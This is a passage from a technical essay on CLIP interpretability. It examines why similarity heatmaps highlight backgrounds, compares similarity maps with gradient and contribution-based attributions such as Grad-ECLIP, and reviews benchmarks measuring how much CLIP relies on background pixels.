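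The precedent has limits as a defence of the red water. BiLRP explained the similarity between two images, not between an image and a text. It also traces the similarity back through the network, whereas a similarity map only compares the network's final vectors. Kauffmann and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to dismiss a strange attribution map, but a strange similarity map needs a different defence.

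### Right about tokens, misleading about pixels

Shao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, examined the attention weights in CLIP's deeper layers. They found that a few patches, which they call "global" patches, attract attention from everywhere in the picture. The class token draws mainly on these patches, although the researchers had expected it to draw on those that show the main objects. They suggest that global patches make the class token's task easier, since it can draw on a few summaries instead of 196 separate patches, and a caption needs only a small part of the visual detail.

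Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, noticed that in the similarity map, patches of background or of a single flat colour match the text much better than patches that show things. As a "potential explanation", they propose that the encoder uses blank patches as registers (storage space). On this account, a patch of open water has little information of its own to keep, so the encoder stores information from other patches there, and the class token collects it later. A token on the bird's wing might then mostly represent brown feathers, while a token on the open water would represent a small brown bird by a stream, which is closer to "water ouzel".

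Yu and colleagues reverse the map because they want to show another model where in the picture to look, and blank patches don't help with that. But if their explanation is correct, the blank patches' tokens delivered the information behind the score, so a map of tokens should mark them, even though a map of pixels should not.

Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, offer a reason why such tokens would resemble the text. Training compares the text embedding with the class token alone, so any correction to a patch has to pass through the class token's attention. With $L$ for the training error, $z_I$ for the image embedding and $a_{0j}$ for the attention that the class token pays to patch $j$, they approximate the correction to the patch's vector $v_j$ as

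$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_I}\,a_{0j}$$

Patches that the class token uses heavily move toward the text, and the others keep their local detail. Lee and Choi tested ViT-L/14 on photographs, each paired with a phrase that refers to one object. They ranked the 576 tokens by similarity to the text and found the object's tokens concentrated near the bottom. The object's tokens also ranked low by similarity to the class token, though not as low. The second result supports the global-token version, since tokens that summarise the picture ought to resemble the class token, which CLIP uses to represent the picture.

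The derivation doesn't fully cover the similarity map, because the map uses the final-layer patch tokens, which have no effect on the score. When Chen and colleagues applied gScoreCAM to a vision transformer, they found that every last-layer gradient outside the class token was zero, so they had to go back one layer. The global-token version therefore depends on the assumption that the final patch tokens still hold what the class token collected from them a layer earlier. Schaffer and colleagues' finding that the inversion is stronger one layer before the end fits that assumption well.

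A more serious difficulty is that Shao and colleagues describe only a few global patches per picture. These could produce the scattered hot spots that Li and colleagues found, but they can't by themselves make the whole lake red. That would require blank patches in general to act as registers, as Yu and colleagues suggest they do.

A second map from Yu and colleagues also conflicts with the global-token version. It shows how well the information each position passes to the class token in the last few layers matches the text, and they report that it accurately locates the objects named in the text. If water tokens were passing on the information about the bird, this map should mark the water. Perhaps the water tokens pass on a general summary that suits many texts, while the bird's tokens supply what is specific to "water ouzel". That would reconcile the global-token version with the second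 map, but the red water would then be a poor explanation of why CLIP chose that label.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

The most direct test is to keep the bird and replace the water with another background, such as a car park. If CLIP used the water as evidence, the score for "water ouzel" should fall. If the encoder only used the water positions to store information, the score should stay about the same, because it can store the same information at car-park positions. The heatmap should then show those positions in red.

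Blocking the red tokens without changing the pixels is a less decisive test, because the context and global-token versions both predict a fall in the score. Varying the layer where the block starts can help distinguish them. Blocking from the first layer removes the water's own content but lets the encoder store its summary elsewhere, while blocking from a late layer cuts off summaries already stored. A larger fall from the late block would therefore favour the global-token version.

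Changing the text tests whether the heat follows meaning. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) reports such a test for Grad-CAM maps, using images of land birds and water birds. With only the bird's name in the labels, 37.2% of the heat fell on the background. Adding the correct background to every label, such as "on water", lowered the share to 33.7%, while adding the wrong one left it almost unchanged at 37.4%. The context version can explain the drop, because water no longer helps to choose between labels that all mention water. However, the effect is small, and it was measured on Grad-CAM maps rather than the similarity map.

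If the maps report global tokens, the red positions should hardly move when the text changes, because the image encoder computes the tokens without using the text. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues find that their reversed similarity map can't single out what the text names. The text encoder may also contribute. Lee and Choi found that, in the last layer, the marker whose final state becomes the text embedding gives 0.68 of its attention to the start marker, which is the same in every text, and only 0.14 to the words that describe the object. These weights don't show how much those words contributed in earlier layers, but the embeddings of different texts may be similar.

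The table compares these predictions with those of the error view and of the view that the map is unrelated to the score.

| Reading | Replace the background pixels | Block the marked tokens | Change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation error | Score barely changes | Score barely changes | Heat avoids whatever the new text names |
| Context | Score falls if the new scene doesn't suit the label | Score falls, especially with a block from the first layer | Heat moves to regions that go with the new text |
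| Global tokens | Score barely changes, and the new background turns red | Score falls, especially with a block that starts late | The same positions stay red, while their raw cosines rise or fall together |
| Map unrelated to the score | Map doesn't predict the change in score | Map doesn't predict the change in score | Map and score can change independently |

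## The case that the similarity map does not explain the score

Anyone who calls a similarity map wrong or faithful assumes that it represents the computation behind the score. Zhao and colleagues question that assumption and argue for a different kind of map, Grad-ECLIP, which they first published in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and extended in 2025.

The objection is that a vision transformer's score depends only on the final class token, so the final patch tokens, which supply every value on the similarity map, can't affect it. Suppose someone ran CLIP on a picture of a lake and, just before the score and map were computed, replaced its 196 final patch tokens with those from a photograph of a tractor. The similarity map would be the tractor photograph's, but the score for "water ouzel" would not change.

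Li and colleagues call the values on the map CLIP's "raw predictions". That name is wrong for a vision transformer, because CLIP makes one prediction for each pair of picture and text. Training never compared a final patch token with a caption, so nothing corrected these tokens when they matched the wrong text. For example, training fitted the last layer's query matrix to the class token, because only that token's query affects the score in that layer, but the patch tokens go through the same matrix.

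### Splitting the score among the patches

If the final patch tokens didn't produce the score, what did? Each layer of a transformer adds to a token without overwriting it, so the final class token $c$ is a sum. It consists of its starting vector $c_0$ and, for each layer $l$, what attention added ($o_l$) and what the feed-forward network added ($f_l$):

$$c=c_0+\sum_{l=1}^{12}(o_l+f_l)$$

CLIP then rescales $c$ (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by $W_I$. For any given image, the rescaling is a fixed multiplication plus a constant, so we can fold it into $W_I$. The projection and the dot product with the text both act on a sum term by term, so the score splits the same way $c$ does.

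Many of these terms matter little. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* describes tests on three OpenCLIP models that replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet, so that they no longer carried information about the individual picture. Replacing all the feed-forward terms at once lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 70.22% to 67.04%. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference. (The early layers are still essential, because the later ones build on their results. They just add little to the class token directly.)

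That leaves the late attention outputs, and each of these is a weighted sum of values. Let $a_i^l$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $i$ in layer $l$, and let $v_i^l$ be that patch's value after the layer's output matrix. Leaving out the minor terms, the score is then

$$s\approx\frac{1}{\lVert z_I\rVert\,\lVert z_T\rVert}\sum_l\sum_i a_i^l\,\big(v_i^l W_I\cdot z_T\big)$$

With several heads, there is one such term per head. A patch's contribution therefore depends on the class token's attention to it and on how well its value matches the text. The final patch tokens $p_j$ do not appear in the formula, since even the last layer computes its values from the patch tokens that enter it.

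### A two-patch example

This example uses a picture with one bird patch and one water patch, and a CLIP with a single layer and a single head. The numbers are invented, and it ignores the lengths of the vectors.

| Patch | Attention from the class token | Match of its value with the text | Contribution to the score | Match of its final token with the text | Similarity map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
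| Bird | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 | blue |
| Water | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | red |

The bird patch supplies 0.24 of the 0.26 score, or 92%. But the similarity map marks the water, because it uses only the two matches in the fifth column.

If the class token instead puts 0.2 of its attention on the bird and 0.8 on the water, with everything else the same, the contributions become 0.06 and 0.08, so most of the score now comes from the water. The similarity map doesn't change, because it isn't computed from the class token's attention. This time the map happens to mark the right patch, but a reader with only the map couldn't tell the two cases apart.

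### How Grad-ECLIP turns the sum into a map

Grad-ECLIP estimates the contributions in the last layer by approximating the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last attention output $o$, with the gradient of the score, $w$, as the weights. Zhao and colleagues choose these weights so that the approximation changes as the real score does when $o$ changes slightly. For each patch, the map multiplies $w\cdot v_i$, which corresponds to the 0.30 and the 0.10 in the example, by the looser weight $\lambda_i$ instead of the attention $a_i$.

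The derivation is approximate. It treats everything after $o$ as linear and has no terms for the feed-forward networks, which is tolerable if their direct effect is as small as the tests on OpenCLIP suggest. It also ignores every layer but the last. When Zhao and colleagues added earlier layers, the maps did worse in deletion and insertion tests, probably because those layers added noise. But earlier layers also contribute to the score, so a one-layer map leaves out some of what it is meant to explain.

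Lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine with another vector, so the gradient's dot product with the whole class token is zero whatever the score. The terms $w\cdot v_i$ therefore can't be portions of a score such as 0.26. They measure how far each patch turned the image embedding toward the text, which is a sensible way to rank patches but doesn't measure what fraction of the score came from the bird.

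The looser weight changes the map most visibly. If three patches have query-key matches of 10, 8 and 4, the softmax gives them attention of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Rescaling the same matches to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.67 and 0, so the middle patch goes from about an eighth of the top patch's weight to two thirds of it. With only two patches, as in the example, the weights would be 1 and 0, so the rescaling alone would remove the water from the map.

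Zhao and colleagues also run CLIP's last attention layer as a single head instead of twelve. Cui and Fan (2026) object in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* that the map then explains an altered model. When Zhao and colleagues kept all the heads, the maps also highlighted some of the context around the object, and the maps for individual heads marked different regions. They prefer the single head because it keeps the map on the object named in the text. This is a weak reason if the map is meant to be faithful, because CLIP may have used the context to compute the score.

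### Contributions measured in CLIP

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, computed patch contributions without gradients. They kept all the heads and passed each patch's weighted values through the layer's own matrices into the space that images and texts share. For objects in the COCO validation set, they then checked how often the patch that best matched the object's name lay inside the object's box, and how much better patches inside the box matched than patches outside it. These are their results for the last layer of ViT-B/16:

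| Vector compared with the text | Best patch inside the box | Average match inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| Patch token entering the layer | 15.7% | −0.013 |
| What attention adds to the patch token | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| The two added together | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Final patch token | 19.9% | −0.042 |
| Patch's value, without the class token's attention | 21.8% | 0.000 |
| Patch's contribution to the class token | 65.7% | 0.275 |

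As in the two-patch example, the real model's final patch tokens match the text slightly better outside the box, while the contributions match it much better inside. ViT-L/14 gave similar results, with 14.0% for the final patch tokens and 68.9% for the contributions.

Most of the loss happens when the layer adds its attention output to the existing token. The last feed-forward network is not the main cause. When Liu and colleagues replaced its output with an average over all positions, the final tokens did about as badly as before.

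The table also complicates the example, because the values alone favour neither the object nor the background. The preference for the object appears only when the class token's attention is included. Attention in the example only makes a contribution larger or smaller, but in CLIP it also determines which of the twelve heads count most at each patch.

The average gap of 0.275 between single patches must be a difference in cosines, not in shares of the score, because the contributions of all 196 patches add up to a score of perhaps 0.3. A cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length, so a patch that added almost nothing to the class token can do as well in this test as one that supplied half the embedding. Liu and colleagues show that what the object's patches add to the class token points toward the object's name, but not that those patches supplied most of the score, as the bird patch does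 in the example.

The heatmaps in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* do keep the lengths. After subtracting the average map for all ImageNet class names, they separate object from background with 75.21% pixel accuracy on ImageNet-Segmentation. So the part of the score specific to one label seems to come largely from the object, but the subtraction removes the part common to all labels, which could come from anywhere in the image.

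### What an unused token can still show

A patch's similarity to the text can still correlate with the patch's contribution to the score, even though the similarity isn't used to compute the score. The patch's final token and its last contribution to the class token both start from the token that entered the last layer, so they share eleven layers of computation. The same matrix $W_I$ also maps both into the text's space, so they are probably related.

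The final tokens do contain information about the picture, since Li and colleagues could outline objects fairly well by reversing the map. *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning* (2022) finds that CLIP's patch tokens are semantically coherent, so they can be used to describe regions, but matching them properly to text took extra training. The tokens seem to be better evidence of which patches belong together than of which patches match the text.

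Readers can't safely reverse the similarity map, because in a minority of images it already favours the object, and reversing it would make it favour the background. Researchers could test whether the map tracks each patch's contribution to the score by correlating the two across the patches of each image. Liu and colleagues compare both the map and the contributions with bounding boxes, but not with each other.

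A patch can also match the text without having contributed to the score. Shao and colleagues suggest that in the last layer the class token passes some of its information back to the patches, which partly restores their local meaning. This is a conjecture, though it fits Schaffer and colleagues' finding that the inversion is weaker in the final layer than in the one before. If it is right, a similarity map highlights some patches because they received information from the class token, whereas an explanation of the score should highlight the patches that supplied information to it.

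The map can be wrong because it is unused, but this doesn't explain why it is inverted in model after model. If this were the only cause, we would expect some maps to favour the object and others the background.

Contribution maps have a related weakness. Patches exchange information in every layer, so part of the bird patch's 0.30 may have come from the water patches, but the formula attributes all of it to the bird patch. Agarwal and colleagues' method blocks a region from the first layer on, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of the region's own pixels.

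### ResNets do use their local vectors

The convolutional versions of CLIP are different. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write out how they compute the image embedding. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of $K$ local vectors. CLIP averages them to make a substitute class token $z_0$, adds position information to all $K+1$ vectors, and lets $z_0$ attend to them once:

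$$z_I=\sum_h\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^h\,z_i\,W^h$$

Here $W^h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$. The local vectors $z_i$ go straight into the embedding, so replacing them with those of a tractor photograph *would* change the score. There are also no later layers or feed-forward networks to leave out. Zhao and colleagues' Grad-ECLIP works on this pooling layer without modification.

A ResNet's similarity map still isn't a map of contributions. A local vector can't be compared with a text until it has gone through $W^h$, so making the map requires some rule for converting local vectors into comparable ones. Li and colleagues treat the pooling layer like a transformer's attention layer, which gives an output at every position, but CLIP uses only the class token's output. So the map's values are by-products here too, although they are only one step away from vectors that CLIP does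 use.

The cosines in the map also leave out the attention weights, which can be very uneven. In the ResNets that Bu and Gandelsman examined, the class token attends extremely strongly to the last position in the grid, the bottom right corner, whatever the picture shows.

A ResNet's map may be inverted even when it is built from actual contributions to the score. Li and colleagues' maps for ResNets were inverted like the others, and Bu and Gandelsman mention "negative localization" in an example map for "dog" that they built from the actual contributions of selected heads. This is only one example, but it suggests that a quantity can contribute to the score and still produce a map that avoids the object.

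### What this means for the error and context views

Zhao and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that the red over the water in the heatmap is not evidence that CLIP relied on the water, but they disagree about the remedy. If the final patch tokens never entered the score, changing them to match the object better doesn't make them explain the score.

The split of the class token also weakens parts of Li and colleagues' diagnosis. They left the feed-forward networks out of the path that computes the *patch* tokens because of a measurement at the class token. But averaging out the feed-forward terms at the class token made OpenCLIP's models slightly worse, so the terms seem to help a little. Liu and colleagues also found that the last layer's attention brought the patch positions closer to the right text, the opposite of what we would expect if that attention were to blame. Attention in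 earlier layers could still be to blame.

This argument removes the similarity map as evidence for the context view, but the view could still be true. The background can affect the score through the route that the formula describes. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* labels attention heads by the texts that best describe their output, and finds that some respond mainly to places. On Waterbirds, a dataset that puts some water birds on land backgrounds and some land birds on water, averaging out the location heads of ViT-L/14 raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads raised it to 57.7% at best. If the background affects the score that much in some pictures, a faithful map should highlight it, and Grad-ECLIP's clean single-head maps are poor evidence that CLIP ignores context.

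The global-token version has to apply to different tokens, so the question is whether the class token gets its information about the bird from water positions in the layers where it can still read them. The contributions that Liu and colleagues computed tend to point to the object in all of the last four layers of ViT-B/16, with the best patch inside the box for 38.4% of objects in the earliest of the four and 65.7% in the last. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' second map and counts against the idea that water tokens in general supply the information specific to "water ouzel". It doesn't rule out that a few global patches receive most of the attention and supply that information, because a few patches would hardly change an average of cosines. Adding up the contributions at their full length, separately for positions on and off the object, would show how much such patches supply.

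## How much CLIP's scores depend on background pixels

The sum over patches shows how much each position contributed to the score, but part of a bird patch's contribution may come from the water. To find out how much CLIP relies on the water, researchers change the background pixels and see whether the label changes. This test doesn't use a heatmap, so it can be used to check one.

### Animals in common and uncommon places

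Wang, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called CounterAnimal for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 labels and collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings of wild species. They removed poor photographs, including those where the animal didn't fill most of the frame, and labelled the backgrounds of the rest as snow, water, grass and so on.

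Then they ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public dataset LAION-400M, with all 1,000 labels to choose from. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the background where the model did best in an "easy" group, and those with the background where it did worst in a "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow, for example, but only 70.91% of those on grass.

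The table gives accuracy for some of the models that they tested, in percent.

| Model | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to pick the groups) | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
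| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels, not CLIP | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

All 21 CLIP models did worse on the hard group. The drop was smaller for larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data, but more training data alone didn't reliably reduce it.

*SwordBench* (2026), which reuses these photographs, takes the drop as a sign that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background. That is probably true, but the drop is a poor measure of how much, because the two groups contain different photographs rather than the same animals on different backgrounds. Accuracy on flamingos fell from 79.70% on water to 55.45% against the sky, and accuracy on vultures fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees. Either drop could come from the pose, since a flamingo with sky behind it is probably flying and a vulture in a tree is probably perched.

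Choosing each animal's best and worst backgrounds by accuracy also guarantees an accuracy gap between the groups, whatever the cause. As expected, the model used to choose the backgrounds has the largest drop.

The models trained on ImageNet labels also lost accuracy, between 7.65 and 20.31 points. Wang and colleagues emphasise that most of them lost less than CLIP did, and conclude that CounterAnimal captures behaviour particular to CLIP. But if the ImageNet models ignored backgrounds, their losses would measure how much harder the hard photographs are for other reasons, and only CLIP's additional loss would be due to its use of the background. For ViT-B/16, that additional loss is 6.5 points. This is only a rough estimate, because ImageNet models surely use backgrounds too.

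Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background to try to measure how much of the gap between the groups it caused. They used a segmentation model to cut each picture into its objects, put each object on plain grey, cropped the image to the object and gave each crop to CLIP ViT-L/14. The gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It should have closed if the background had caused all of it.

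To get the figure of 8.5, Rubinstein and colleagues treated the cut-out that gave the true label the highest probability as the animal. They also tried a rule that doesn't need the true label, choosing the cut-out that a group of CLIP models is least uncertain about. That gave 8.8, so using the true label hardly matters here. Removing the background eliminated roughly six of the fifteen points. They conclude that the common photographs may simply be easier by 8 to 10 points.

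Their method also has a flaw, because cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes a mask as a hint but still receives the background, and the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2. Still, six points is close to the excess that CLIP ViT-B/16 showed over its ImageNet counterpart. The two estimates use different encoders and have different flaws, so I wouldn't rely on their agreement, but both suggest that the background accounts for less than half of the CounterAnimal drop.

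### The same objects in new places

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR ("controlled variants") because of CounterAnimal's weaknesses. It contains 33,000 pictures in which the object stays the same and the background changes. They took 50 photographs of each of 33 ImageNet classes, from African elephants to dishwashers, and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track and a living room. They instructed Emu2 to leave the object unchanged.

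CLIP ViT-B/16, again with 1,000 labels to choose from, had an accuracy 23.78 percentage points lower on these pictures than on the original photographs. The drop varied widely by class. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points each for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. So CLIP struggles to recognise the water ouzel, the bird whose heatmap marks the water, away from its usual surroundings.

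Agarwal and colleagues also grouped CLIP's predictions by background, with the same mixture of objects in front of each one. The most common predictions were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car" on railway tracks, and "water ouzel" and "hermit crab" on rocky shores. If only the objects mattered, the most common predictions would be much the same on every background.

However, an edited picture may differ from the original in more than its background. Emu2 can alter an object's edges, lighting or texture despite its instructions, which would probably hurt recognition of a slug more than of a warplane. If asked for a railway track, it may well add a train too, making "locomotive" a reasonable answer.

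COVAR already contains edited pictures with suitable backgrounds, showing polar bears in snow and camels in the desert. Comparing those with edited pictures of polar bears in the desert and camels in snow would largely separate the effect of the background from the damage done by editing. Agarwal and colleagues compare the edited pictures only with the original photographs, so the background's effect is probably smaller than 23.78 points.

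### How many mistakes the background causes

A fall in accuracy doesn't show why a particular picture went wrong. For that, Agarwal and colleagues use the blocking method described earlier, which they call Cluster-based Concept Importance, or CCI. (It forms its clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting vectors into groups.)

They apply it to CLIP's mistakes as follows:

1. They draw the CCI map for the label that CLIP wrongly chose.
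2. GroundedSAM, a segmentation tool that takes text instructions, outlines the foreground. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures with existing masks, its outlines had an average IoU of 0.93 with those masks.
3. They compute how well the map overlaps with the foreground and with the background, and call the mistake foreground-driven or background-driven accordingly.
4. If it is foreground-driven, they ask the language model GPT-4o whether the wrong label looks similar to the right one. A chimpanzee labelled "siamang" (a kind of gibbon) counts as a fine-grained confusion.

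For ViT-B/16, Agarwal and colleagues put background-driven mistakes at 6.7% on CounterAnimal and 15.6% on COVAR's new backgrounds, compared with the 9.1% on ImageNet mentioned earlier. They don't say what these are percentages of, but the figures must be shares of the mistakes, not of all pictures. Otherwise, fine-grained confusions alone would affect 60.4% of CounterAnimal pictures, yet CLIP got only 46.6% of even the hard photographs wrong.

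Multiplying by the error rate gives the share of all pictures:

| Pictures, ViT-B/16 | Wrong label | Background-driven, of mistakes | Background-driven, of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, common background | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon background | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| COVAR, smaller objects | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

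(The error rates for CounterAnimal are a few points higher than those that Wang and colleagues give for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, perhaps because of different label texts.)

On these figures, background-driven mistakes explain only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between CounterAnimal's two groups, about a tenth, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues closed about 40% of the gap by removing the background. The results differ partly because the encoders differ, and partly because a background can lead CLIP to a mistake either by suggesting a wrong label or just by failing to support the right one. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear". The score for "brown bear" may have come from the animal's shape and had nothing to do with the grass. The mistake happened because there was no snow to raise the score for "ice bear", ImageNet's name for the species, above the score for "brown bear". CCI would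 classify this mistake as foreground-driven, which is correct for the "brown bear" score but leaves out the background's role in the mistake.

The same applies to COVAR, where background-driven mistakes occur on 7.5% of the pictures, so they can account for at most a third of the 23.78 points lost.

Close calls cause a related problem. Peng and colleagues write down when an unfamiliar scene $z'$ makes CLIP choose a wrong label. With $t_x$ for the text of the right label and $t_{x'}$ for the text of the wrong one, the lead of the right label is roughly

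$$\delta\approx\big(\langle e_x,t_x\rangle-\langle e_x,t_{x'}\rangle\big)-\big(\langle e_{z'},t_{x'}\rangle-\langle e_{z'},t_x\rangle\big)$$

The left bracket is how much the object favours the right label, and the right bracket is how much the scene favours the wrong one. Suppose a photo shows a water ouzel in a garden. The bird adds 0.210 to the score for "water ouzel" and 0.205 to the score for "robin", while the garden adds 0.042 and 0.050 respectively. The totals are 0.252 and 0.255, so CLIP predicts "robin". The garden caused the error, although the bird supplied four fifths of the "robin" score. A heatmap of that score should mark the bird, and the mistake would count as a fine-grained confusion. Fine-grained confusions are by far the largest group of mistakes, so if even a small fraction of them were like this one, the background would account for noticeably more of CLIP's mistakes.

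The method for sorting mistakes has its own biases. GroundedSAM's prompt includes both the named class and "foreground objects", so a bucket next to an animal counts as foreground. If the bucket misled CLIP, the 9.1% would exclude that mistake, even though it is context use in the wider sense. Other objects and people can affect CLIP's predictions. Peng and colleagues found that on a gender-balanced set of photographs, the gap in CLIP's accuracy between men and women varied with the objects around them, in line with how often each object appears with each gender.

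Object size also matters, because when the background fills most of the frame, a randomly spread map will overlap more with the background than with the object. CounterAnimal leaves out photographs with small animals, which should keep its percentage low. To produce COVAR's smaller objects, Agarwal and colleagues extended each picture outward, up to eight times, with a model that painted in more surroundings. The background-driven share then rose in all 18 models tested, from between 14.0% and 36.0% to between 28.4% and 50.7%. Some of that rise may come only from the larger background area, but some seems to reflect CLIP relying more on the background. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant beside a railway track, then called it a freight car once it was smaller, and the heat moved from the elephant to the surroundings.

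All of these percentages leave out correct answers, such as the water ouzel on the lake. This is their most important limitation here, because the background in ordinary photographs usually suits the object, so a model that relies on the background will usually be right.

CCI is itself a heatmap, so using it to judge what other heatmaps should show is a bit circular. But it is built from measured changes in the score, and it did better than the other methods in Agarwal and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests.

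### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need a heatmap or a generator. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, and the model only has to say whether each one is a water bird or a land bird. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

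| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Land birds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP does 18.2 points worse on water birds and 8.6 points worse on land birds when the background is wrong. Pasting leaves visible edges on both backgrounds, so the edges can't easily explain these drops. But the task may exaggerate the effect of the background if the label texts are "waterbird" and "landbird". Those labels practically name the backgrounds, so a picture of a lake will match "waterbird" better for that reason alone. The label "water ouzel" has the same problem, but "slug" doesn't.

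Removing the background helps here too. Rubinstein and colleagues raised ViT-L/14's accuracy in its worst group from 83.6% to 96.0% with grey backgrounds. Using the correct label to choose the cut-out matters a great deal this time, because with only two labels and several cut-outs, picking the one that most favours the correct label would raise accuracy even if the cut-outs were noise. The rule that doesn't use the correct label gave 86.8%, which may be too low because the rule sometimes picks something other than the bird. The real benefit is probably between those two results.

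Other researchers remove background information inside CLIP instead of editing the picture. Averaging out the location heads, as described earlier, does this, but someone had to find those heads by reading descriptions of them. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, find them automatically. Using pictures of birds on the wrong background, they measure how much each head favoured the right label over the other one. Heads that have more influence in the pictures CLIP got wrong than in those it got right probably carry information about the background, and heads with the opposite pattern probably carry information about the bird.

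Yeo and colleagues replace the output of the background heads with its average over the dataset, and strengthen the bird heads using descriptions written by GPT-4o. They report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods that need no training. The gain comes from both steps, so it doesn't measure the background's influence alone. Treating only the most important head already helped considerably, which shows that the influence is concentrated in a few heads.

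Peng and colleagues instead estimate the embedding CLIP would produce for an image's background alone. They weight each patch's contribution to the class token, giving the most weight to patches that match none of the labels. Then they subtract the label probabilities that this embedding produces. This improves average and worst-group accuracy on several datasets, which would be hard to explain if the background contributed nothing. The weighting assumes that a patch matching no label is background, but patches on a poorly recognised bird might also match no label.

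Background is only one of the odd things that CLIP uses. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, split the final class token into recognisable components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary (here 64 out of 30,000). To estimate how much component $j$ contributed to a score $s$, they multiply its strength $a_j$ by the gradient:

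$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

This approximates how far the score would fall without the component. They found hundreds of components that contributed in unexpected ways. Many involved ambiguous words, compound nouns or text in the image, and others involved quirks of the dataset.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that CLIP is less prone to such quirks when it compares images with text than when someone trains a simple classifier on its image embeddings. The truck classifier that depended on a logo was trained on embeddings, so it may have relied on the logo more than CLIP's own scores would. This makes it a weaker precedent for trusting strange heatmaps.

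### What this means for background-highlighting maps

Li and colleagues found that similarity maps favour the background on average for every encoder and dataset they tested. Agarwal and colleagues, however, attribute only a minority of mistakes to the background. Together, these findings might seem to show that the maps exaggerate the background's role several times over.

But the map figures compare average cosines for the right label across all pictures, while the error figures concern the score for the wrong label, only in the pictures that CLIP got wrong. CLIP could therefore depend on the background in most of the pictures it labels correctly, even if the background causes only 6.7% of its mistakes.

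Waterbirds allows a better comparison because in some of its pictures, such as those of water birds on land, the bird and the background suggest different labels. If the background usually had more influence, CLIP would usually mislabel these pictures. It correctly labels 70.1% of water birds on land and 90.5% of land birds on water. A general bias toward one label could raise only one of these figures. So in most of these pictures the bird influences CLIP's choice more than the background does, even though the background has an unusually direct link to the label.

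Other tests give similar results. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ViT-L/14 correctly labels 91.9% of ImageNet-9 images in which objects appear on backgrounds taken at random from other images, though the broad categories make this easier. On COVAR, ViT-B/16 gets 52.2% right, compared with about 76% on the original photographs, even though most of the backgrounds don't suit the object and the editing may have damaged the images.

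These experiments are strong evidence that a typical similarity map doesn't show what decided the label. If CLIP relied mainly on the red areas, swapping the background should have ruined its accuracy, and it didn't. The experiments are weaker evidence against the claim that the background supplies much of the raw score, because they all measure accuracy, which wouldn't change if replacing a lake lowered the scores for all bird labels equally. Recording the cosine similarity before and after each swap would settle this without new pictures.

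These experiments are also not evidence against context use in particular classes, or against attribution maps that mark the background in particular pictures. Accuracy on water ouzels fell by more than half in new surroundings, which is consistent with CCI's map marking the lake. The experiments also can't rule out global tokens, which should persist when the background changes.

Four of the encoders that Li and colleagues mapped also appear in Wang and colleagues' results, which allows a rough check of whether the maps track context use. On ImageNet-S50, the encoders with larger CounterAnimal drops tend to have more strongly inverted maps, while on COCO the order is almost reversed. Four encoders are too few to prove anything, but if the maps tracked context use, larger drops should go with stronger inversion on both datasets.

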